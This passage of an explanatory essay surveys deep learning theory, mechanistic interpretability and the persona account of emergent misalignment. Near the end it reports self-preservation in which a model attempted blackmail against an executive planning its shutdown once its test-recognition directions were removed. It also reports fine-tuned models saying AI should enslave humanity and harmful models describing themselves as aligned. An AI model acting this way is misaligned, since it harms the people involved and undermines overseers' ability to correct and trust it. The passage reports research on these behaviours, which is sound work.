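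A second prediction is that a wider network should do at least as well as a narrower one with the same settings throughout training. The researchers tested this on transformers from 256 to 32,768 units wide. It held except for a brief period early in training, which they attributed to chance because they had trained each model only once.

The calculation covers width. *Tensor Programs V* offers only experimental support for copying settings to deeper networks, larger batches or longer training runs, though this worked in many of the experiments. The best size for the random starting weights didn't carry over well to deeper networks. Settings that guard against overfitting don't carry over in general, since they also depend on the amount of data.

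Even for width, the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works. It describes what happens as networks become infinitely wide. If the small model were already close to that limit in every respect, it would perform as well as the large one, making the large one unnecessary. The method is therefore useful only if the best settings stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. They evidently do, but the original theory doesn't explain why. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network, which largely determine the best settings, stabilise quickly as width grows.

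### The Discretization Hypothesis

Much of this work relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the assumption that finite networks approximate an infinitely large one. Weather forecasters make a similar approximation when they divide the atmosphere into cells because they can't calculate the air at every point. Smaller cells bring the forecast closer to the exact solution of the equations but take more computing. Under the hypothesis, the infinite network would be the exact solution, and a developer who uses a finite one accepts some error to save money. The same may apply to the learning rate, where the exact solution would take infinitely small steps.

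Simon and colleagues say their hypothesis would be wrong if being finite gave models a general benefit that developers couldn't get in any other way. For example, it would be refuted if a model did better on many tasks because it was small, and no adjustment to a larger model could reproduce the benefit.

The condition is hard to meet because nobody can try every other way. Large learning rates look like a possible counterexample. In one standard setting, Damian and colleagues found that networks trained with larger steps did better on new examples, so the error from finite steps seemed to help. But if long steps act like a penalty on sharpness, as the work on smooth paths suggests, a developer could get the same benefit by taking tiny steps and adding that penalty directly. The hypothesis then survives, but only because of the words "in any other way".

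The hypothesis also needs to specify which infinite network it refers to. Yang and Hu found two kinds of infinite-width limit, and in one of them the network learns no new features. Infinite depth also has two candidate limits, depending on how much each layer contributes, and Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which matters more. If a finite network outperformed one limit, a defender of the hypothesis could switch to another. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise yet.

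### How much the theory has achieved

Some researchers doubt that a theory of deep learning is possible. A milder criticism is that supporters of learning mechanics make a better case that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful. Another is that the field mostly derives results that experimenters already knew. This is fair for much of the work, including the explanation of why sharpness stays near 2/η, which came after the discovery that it does. It is less fair to μP, from which developers learned something new about models they hadn't trained. It is partly fair to work on the edge of stability, because other researchers had conjectured in 2020 that sharpness rises until it reaches the stability limit, and full-batch experiments later confirmed this.

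Another complaint is that the theory has had little effect on practice. The main exception is again μP, but engineers could have found similar rules by trial and error or from very simple models. One critic also says that engineers have told them the academic theory is no help with large language models. That evidence is anecdotal, but Simon and colleagues themselves write that theory plays little role in everyday deep learning practice.

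They anticipate this objection in their paper. They expect a theory of whole language models to take a long time, and hope that "local theories" of single parts will be useful before then. Examples include rules for scaling settings and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data. This research strategy seems sound, since each local theory can fail on its own. But the success of several local theories doesn't show that they will fit together, which a comprehensive theory requires.

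Work from the second half of 2026 suggests that theories of deep learning don't fit together yet. In July, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) described deep learning theory as a family of partly overlapping programmes, with separate accounts of what networks can represent, why training succeeds and why models do well on new data. In September, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) concluded that a theory connecting training, representations and performance in modern networks "has yet to emerge". Most exact results still need strong assumptions about the network or its data.

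Even if the pieces did connect, learning mechanics would still have a more basic limit, because it isn't meant to identify the procedure that a particular model has learned. It could correctly predict a model's loss and the best learning rate for training it without explaining how the model adds two numbers or why it gave a user the wrong date. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics and leave such questions to what they call the biology of deep learning, in which researchers look inside a trained network for the parts that produce its behaviour.

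## Explaining behaviour by mechanisms found inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the procedures that a particular trained network carries out, which theories of training do not specify. Researchers propose a mechanism and test it by intervening on the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and found that it adds numbers along two paths at once. For 36 + 59, one path works out that the total ends in 5 and the other that it is close to 92, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

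### What the field assumes

Most of this work relies on three assumptions, each of which could be false: that models store features as directions, that they store more features than they have dimensions, and that features combine into circuits.

"Feature" can mean a property of the text, such as being in French, or whatever inside the model encodes that property. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word for both. The assumption about directions concerns the encoding. It says that the activations at one point in the network are roughly a weighted sum:

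activations ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Each d is the fixed direction for one feature, and each s is that feature's strength in the current text. Most of the strengths are zero at any one time.

Joshua Engels and colleagues reported exceptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). In several small models, the representations of the days of the week lie around a circle, and so do those of the months. A circle needs two dimensions, and neither is meaningful alone. The circle suits problems such as "Two days from Sunday is" because each day forward is a turn of 360°/7, or about 51°, and Saturday leads back to Sunday. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 such problems with days and 143 of 144 with months. When the researchers moved its activations to another day's place on the circle, the answer changed almost as much as when they replaced all the activations in that layer.

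So not every feature is a single direction. A defender can revise the claim to say that most features are single directions and a few occupy a plane. That's reasonable, but the revised claim rules out less than the original, and a version that allowed features of any shape would rule out almost nothing.

The second assumption is superposition, which also underlies one proposed explanation of scaling laws. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but suppose a network stores five features, A to E, as arrows in that plane, spaced 72° apart. It reads each feature's strength from how far the activations extend along that feature's arrow.

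| Features present | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the network ignores readings of 0.31 or less, it identifies A correctly when A is alone. When A and C occur together, it misses both and wrongly detects B. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that tiny networks with two dimensions stored two features and dropped the rest when features were common. When the features were rare enough, the networks stored five in a pentagon like this one.

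Superposition would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations using only a few directions at a time from a large set. These directions are candidate features, which researchers label by reading the texts in which they are active.

The third assumption is that features, or the components that handle them, form circuits whose connections carry out a procedure. A claim about a specific circuit is easier to refute than this general assumption, because it implies what should happen when someone changes a part of the circuit.

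### A circuit that continues repeated patterns

If a text contains an unusual name made of the tokens "Zan" and "der", and "Zan" comes up again later, a good predictor should expect "der" next, even if the name appears nowhere in its training text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a circuit that makes this prediction. The circuit uses attention heads, the units within a layer's attention step that each fetch information from earlier tokens.

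1. A head in an early layer adds to each token's activations a record of the token before it. The activations for "der" now contain "comes after Zan".
2. At the second "Zan", a head in a later layer looks for a token marked "comes after Zan", finds "der", and raises its probability.

Olsson and colleagues call the second head an induction head. Since it relies on the output of an earlier head, the circuit needs at least two layers. This leads to the prediction that, at some point in training, models with two or more layers should become much better at using earlier text, while one-layer models should not. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the difference grew abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such jump.

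Next, the researchers altered the models so that a single head could see the preceding token without help from another head. If the explanation was right, one-layer models should now improve abruptly too, and they did. Deeper models improved earlier than before. The researchers also switched off heads one at a time. In small models made only of attention layers, induction heads accounted for nearly all of the ability to learn from earlier text.

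Induction heads are one of the best-supported mechanisms in the field. Olsson and colleagues also suggested that these heads might cause most in-context learning in large models, but they had only correlations to support this. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested the idea on 12 language models by switching off different kinds of head. When a prompt contained a few examples of a task, performance depended mainly on another kind of head, which encodes the task as a whole, and this was more pronounced in larger models. Induction heads therefore explain less of in-context learning than Olsson and colleagues suggested, although many of the task-encoding heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training.

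### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced computations in larger models with what they call attribution graphs. They trained a replacement for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features in place of the neurons that process information at each token. For a given prompt, software calculates how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The researchers then remove minor contributions and group related features by hand.

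One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model works this out in two steps rather than recalling a memorised completion. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, not Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the same features in Haiku.

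| Change | What the graph implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" does not | As implied, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, "Texas" does not | As implied |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model no longer names a capital | As implied |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model outputs "Sacramento" | As implied |

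The last result is the most impressive because neither California nor Sacramento appears in the prompt. The researchers took the California features from a separate prompt about Oakland. They settled on the feature labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

Some of the agreement in the first two rows may come from the method. The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the effects on other features before that layer match the graph automatically. They therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence. They also found that "Dallas" features contribute directly to "Austin", so the model takes a shortcut alongside the two steps.

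The method can also show that researchers' expectations were wrong. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to write rhyming couplets by choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. But after a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit". Steering these features changed the final word only when applied at the line break, where the plan appeared in the graph. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

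These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues reported that, for a smaller research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a varied set of prompts. The parts of the original's computation that the replacement fails to reproduce appear in the graph as error terms, which nobody can interpret.

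A prompt that yields no clear graph doesn't count against any claim, so the figure of a quarter isn't a success rate for predictions. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. Each one is falsifiable, but together they can't be used to predict how the model will handle the next prompt.

### Tests where there should be nothing to find

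In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They tested 8,064 small volumes against a threshold that one in 1,000 would pass by chance, so they could expect about eight false alarms. Sixteen volumes passed, some of them in the salmon's brain. None passed after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

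In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against an explicit alternative.

Thomas Heap and colleagues ran such a test in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with about 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each candidate feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. The probes that read board positions from game-playing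 models had easily passed this kind of test.

Random weights scramble the input but don't erase it, so a direction in an untrained network can still respond to the word "dog". The label "dog" is then correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues concluded that the usual scores are not enough, and called for measures of how abstract a feature is.

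*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) put the random values into the autoencoder instead. It compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which the directions, or the times at which they are active, were partly random:

| Measure, where higher is better | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading properties from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
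| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The same study tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. This is serious evidence against the idea that a sparse autoencoder's directions are the model's own units, at least for the designs tested.

Defenders can answer that the best evidence comes from interventions, not readable labels. A network with random weights doesn't complete the sentence about Dallas with "Austin", so there is no such behaviour for a swap to change. This reply is sound in the Dallas case, since swapping in meaningless directions would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

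But interventions can also mislead if researchers have enough freedom in choosing what to change. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations. They then copy those activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and check that the output changes as it would if someone had changed the variable in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the match can be any function of the activations, then under fairly mild conditions any network fits any algorithm. They also tested randomly initialised language models that couldn't work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The models still matched an algorithm for that task in 100% of the tests.

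Assuming that features are directions simplifies the work and also restricts which matches researchers may use. Without some restriction, the test can't fail, so researchers who loosen the assumption to allow circles and other shapes need to set a new limit before running the experiment.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a well-tested circuit may not be the only one that explains a model's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits, or parts of the network that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit could also be read as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

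XOR shows why several explanations can fit the same network. "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" are different procedures that give the same answer for every input, and the four possible inputs provide little evidence to distinguish them. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which should rule out more candidate explanations, but it also has far more parts that could form a circuit, and nobody can list all the candidates.

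Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that researchers have found many separate groups of components in real models doing exactly the same job. After switching off one component, researchers have also seen others take over its job, which they call self-repair. Disabling a mechanism may therefore leave the model's output unchanged, even if the model normally uses that mechanism.

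Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. An explanation might be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, even if other explanations work equally well. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true set of parts. When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same model, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Many researchers see this as a sign that they haven't found the real features yet. Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where one explanation treats a neuron's firing as a basic step and another treats it as the product of ion channels. Neither level is more real, and which is more useful depends on the purpose.

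That's a good answer to feature splitting, where a coarse and a fine description can both be true. It works less well for rival circuits. If two explanations predict different results from disabling the same component, at most one is right, whatever purpose they serve. If they predict the same result for every possible intervention, the choice between them may not matter. Most of the 45,500 readings have been tested only on whether they reproduce XOR's four outputs, so further interventions could rule out many of them.

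### A theory borrowed from neuroscience

Circuits explain one behaviour at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) tested a more general claim about how a model organises its internal work. The claim is based on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. On this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness, and we become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, where all the processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, asked whether language models contain something with the same functions. They took no position on whether models have experiences.

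They looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer they calculated how a small change in the activations h would change the final activations, at the same token or any later one, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The researchers multiply a layer's activations by J, and then by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. This gives a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to output at some point. They call this method the Jacobian lens. Each word has its own direction, and combinations of a few of these directions make up the J-space.

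They then tested five properties of a workspace, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In most tests, they swapped the direction for one word with the direction for another and left the rest of the activations unchanged.

| Property | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report its contents | It silently picks a sport, and "soccer" becomes "rugby" | The new item reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials |
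| The model can control them | It thinks of citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting | "Orange" appeared in the lens, and such words almost never did without an instruction |
| Reasoning uses them | For the legs of the animal that spins webs, "spider" becomes "ant" | "8" became "6", and 70% of such swaps worked |
| Many processes can use them | "France" becomes "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | 76 of 192 such swaps worked |
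| Routine processing doesn't need them | For a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" becomes "French" | Asked for an author in that language, the model gave Victor Hugo, but it continued the passage in Spanish |

The first property is almost guaranteed because the researchers defined the lens by its effect on words, but the others could have turned out to be false. A good control also shows that the J-space itself matters. The researchers split the activation pattern for a concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, and the rest. When they swapped items using patterns of equal size, the J-space part brought the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

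The result was weakest for use by many processes, where fewer than half of the swaps worked. Swaps failed mostly when the original concept appeared only faintly in the lens, as with small numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may store such concepts in directions that don't match any single token. They added this auxiliary assumption after the failures, but they could test it. If it is right, a better lens for concepts of several tokens should make more of the swaps work.

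The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space can't be false if an automatic task is defined as one that doesn't need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues say that one could define it this way. They also admit that they can't tell beforehand whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

The researchers also tested a broader range of tasks by removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token. Sonnet 4.5 still judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it did much worse on translation, summaries and two-step questions. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its steps, which makes sense if the written steps replace the internal ones. Its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic's public summary is too simple when it lists the recall of simple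 facts among the things that don't involve the J-space.

### Workspace or working memory

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's neural version, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The brain keeps information in its workspace by passing signals round in loops, while a transformer passes them through its layers once for each token. The J-space also seemed too large, with about 25 active directions, while human working memory usually holds three or four items. A later experiment showed that many of these directions belong to the same idea. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the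 J-space at a time.

Dehaene and Naccache's most useful objection was that the first version of the study hadn't shown ignition. In the brain, a stimulus near the limit of awareness either enters the workspace fully or fades, with little in between. They proposed a test with graded stimuli. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' token vectors, in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, where other measurements had already placed the start of the workspace, the activations settled on one country or the other.

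This comes close to a successful novel prediction, since the theory implied the result and its founders asked for the test. But Gurnee and colleagues note that other researchers had already found sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models, so a sharp switch was less surprising than it would seem from the theory's history alone.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers a simpler account in his commentary. A model that solves a problem in several steps must store the intermediate results somewhere, and a standard format that many parts of the network can read is an efficient way to do so. He would therefore expect a kind of working memory even without global workspace theory. He is convinced that this working memory exists and replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but he doesn't endorse the comparison with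 the brain. Most of the five tests can't be used to distinguish the two accounts, because a shared working memory would also pass them. Ignition and a narrow limit on capacity are better tests, since working memory alone doesn't require them.

Nanda also considers a rival explanation for successful swaps, which applies to the Dallas experiment too. The model might have no intermediate step and get Paris by combining a general "Frenchness" with "capital city". Swapping France for China would then change the answer directly, and swapping the answers themselves should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which supports a real sequence of steps. On some prompts in Qwen, however, Nanda found that both swaps worked about equally well, so the rival explanation may be right in some cases.

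### Theories or tools

Williams and colleagues draw on a philosophical account of mechanisms under which an explanation must describe the interactions between parts as well as the parts. The J-space results are incomplete by that standard. As Nanda points out, the lens finds the variables that a model stores but reveals little about how the model computes them. Gurnee and colleagues also say that they haven't identified what brings a concept into the J-space. The explanation of induction heads comes much closer to meeting the standard, since it specifies the parts, the order in which they work and what each passes on.

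Simon and colleagues, who call this kind of work the biology of deep learning, write that "no mechanics is a qualitative science". Lindsey and colleagues accept the comparison with biology. They call their field "pre-paradigmatic" and argue that qualitative investigations are the best way to judge a method, as they were for the microscope. A qualitative claim can still be falsifiable, as the Dallas experiment shows, but it rarely provides a number, such as how often the two-step route will fail on new questions of the same kind.

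Researchers also disagree about whether to keep pursuing full explanations. In March 2025, Nanda's team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and made research on them a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team said it would shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to problems on which it could measure progress. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied the same month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the original goal. He and his colleagues had trained networks in which nearly all the weights are zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, they found small circuits that still did the task when the rest of the network was neutralised.

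A tool can be useful without being a correct theory, but people who act on its results need to know whether they are right. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional situation in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 trials, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the directions for such words from its activations, the model attempted blackmail 13 times. They conclude that recognising the test had helped restrain it. Nanda thinks there is probably some such effect, but warns that the edit may mainly have stopped the model from writing that the situation was a test, which would itself change what it wrote next. Researchers could test this explanation by blocking those words in the output, without editing the activations, and checking whether blackmail becomes as common.

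## Explaining an assistant's conduct by the character it has learned

People who deploy an assistant need to know how it will behave in general, not just which circuit produces one answer. Some researchers think an assistant behaves like a character the model learned from its training text. Much of the evidence comes from an experiment whose result few researchers expected.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (briefly trained further) assistants that developers had already trained to be helpful and harmless. The new training data was 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to a press summary by Nature Asia. It also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none.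 Some of the harmful answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice.

The team named this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means conduct that conflicts with what developers intend. Experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate depends heavily on the questions. The 20% rate came from eight selected questions, and the rate was 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The rate also depends on the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

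Training on secure code had no such effect. Insecure code had little or no effect if the training data presented it openly as material for a course on computer security. The insecure code was nearly the same with or without that context, so its flaws alone can't explain the harmful answers. The two datasets differed in what they implied about whoever wrote the code.

### From role play to a selected character

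The explanation that followed goes back to earlier writing about pretrained models. Their training text contains the words of scientists, internet trolls and fictional villains, and a model that predicts it well has to continue each of them in character. In *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that this makes GPT models a new kind of system, a simulator, which can produce characters of every kind without sharing their aims. Earlier writers had expected an AI to be an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. In January 2023, the blog described ChatGPT as a model trained to play one character, the assistant.

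Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrated the idea with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a user asks a model to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The model names a violin. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a cello, which fits all the earlier answers equally well. That wouldn't happen if the model had settled on a violin at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think that a model likewise keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one, and that each new line narrows the range.

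They wrote mainly about pretrained models and offered a vocabulary rather than a claim about what happens inside the network. Newer models may also play the game differently, since Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can represent a sport it has silently picked before naming it.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, apply these ideas to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. That character's traits then largely determine how the product behaves. This would explain some odd behaviour that no developer would have trained for. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes one case in which Claude told staff that it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue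 blazer and a red tie".

The account also includes a rule for predicting the effects of training. Training the Assistant to give a particular answer to a prompt should make it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the rule implies that training the Assistant to do this will make it more malicious in general.

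By 2023, writers had already described models as able to play many characters, and post-training as a way to settle on one. The claim that a narrow flaw in the training data shifts the whole character came only after the surprising insecure-code result. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI) proposed it in June 2025, and Marks and colleagues stated it as a general rule in February 2026. This account therefore explains the insecure-code result and its control only in retrospect.

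One earlier experiment fits the account. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen only descriptions of this behavior and no examples of it.

### How a few examples could shift the character

Marks and colleagues describe a strict version of the account in which fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule, so that each training example raises the probability of the characters most likely to have written it.

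Suppose there are only three candidates. A competent, honest programmer writes flawed code 1% of the time, while a careless one and a malicious one each do so half the time. If the user asks for flawed code, all three are equally likely to supply it. With invented starting probabilities, this gives:

| Character | At the start | After 1 flawed answer | After 2 flawed answers | After 2, if the user asked for flaws |
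|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 15% | 0.4% | 90% |
| Careless | 9% | 76% | 90% | 9% |
| Malicious | 1% | 8% | 10% | 1% |

The last column reproduces the control. When every character would give the same answer, the answer is no evidence about which one is speaking.

The other columns show how much the prediction depends on auxiliary assumptions. If the malicious and careless programmers both write flawed code 50% of the time, the malicious programmer's share never rises above 10%, however many flawed answers the model sees. If the malicious programmer writes flawed code 60% of the time instead, its share reaches 81% after 20 examples. Nobody has measured such probabilities in a real model, so the account predicts the direction of a shift much better than its size.

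Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version is too strong. The looser account still rules out several results:

- Training on answers that almost any character would give shouldn't change the Assistant's character much.
- Data that point to a different character should shift the Assistant towards it even on unrelated topics, whether or not that character is harmful.
- The shift should work through representations of characters that the model already had before fine-tuning.
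- An assistant shouldn't behave in ways that are extremely different from any person, fictional character or machine in the training text.

### Shifts in a stated direction

In 2025, two groups showed that developers can keep a model from becoming broadly harmful by changing the prompts in its training data so that the user explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour. This is called inoculation prompting. The result supports the account, but the method is so close to Betley's original control that its success was not very surprising.

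A harmless example is a better test. Marks and colleagues recount that researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true between 1876 and 1889. The account implies this answer, because someone who uses those names probably lived in the nineteenth century. An explanation that covers only harm, such as the loss of safety training, does not.

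Tice and colleagues reported in 2026 that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding more descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better. We'd expect this if post-training selects from characters the model learned in pretraining.

### Looking for the character inside the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the character in GPT-4o's activations. They reproduced the insecure-code result and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. In every field, 6,000 examples of bad advice made the model broadly harmful, and good advice did not. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 2.1 million features, and checked which features became more active after the harmful fine-tuning.

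From 1,000 candidate features, the researchers kept the ten that changed the behaviour most when strengthened or weakened. The most effective one responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Its activity also separated all the harmful models they tested from the harmless ones.

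The ten features were chosen for their effect on harmful behaviour, so it's no surprise that they control it. But most of them also respond to villains, sarcasm or fiction, when they could have responded to program code or to nothing that people can recognise.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model give harmful answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the same features could return a harmful model to nearly its original rate of harmful answers. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The search shows which text activates the features, but not that those stories created them. To show that, someone would have to pretrain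 the model again without the stories and find the features missing or weaker.

Further training can also reverse the shift. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become harmful after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which removed almost all the harmful answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, as the account implies, since good advice on any subject is evidence of a helpful character. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the habit of writing insecure code can partly outlast the change of character.

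### Harmful models that call themselves safe

If fine-tuning selects a single malicious character, the model's description of itself should match that character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, and separately asked it whether a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system fitted it better.

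| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models also had to pick out their own answers from pairs. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The model trained on insecure code did so 14% of the time when its answer was very harmful and 97% of the time when it was harmless. An initial test on Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split.

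So harmful data don't all select the same malicious character. Wang and colleagues had already found that models trained on different data misbehave in different ways. For instance, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, and their features for sarcasm were more active. A defender can say that the account allows each kind of data to select its own character. Obviously wrong advice could come from a joker, and subtly wrong advice from someone who means harm.

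That defence is harder to apply to a model that behaves badly and claims to be good. If the character can be called a liar, then a harmful model that admits it is misaligned and one that denies it would both confirm the account. Researchers could test this claim by looking inside the model, because features for deception should be active when a lying character calls itself safe. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some data strengthen the traits behind harmful answers without affecting those behind self-description. In a preliminary look at the activations, they found that the two sets of traits lie along nearly independent directions in every model. If that holds up, the traits that make up a "character" are less closely linked than the word suggests, and a shift in one is weaker evidence about the others.

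### Erosion, collapse or an easier solution

Rival accounts explain the spread of harmful behaviour without assuming that the model has learned a malicious character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* holds that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety alignment. On this view, the harmful behaviour existed before post-training suppressed it, and narrow fine-tuning gradually undoes that suppression.

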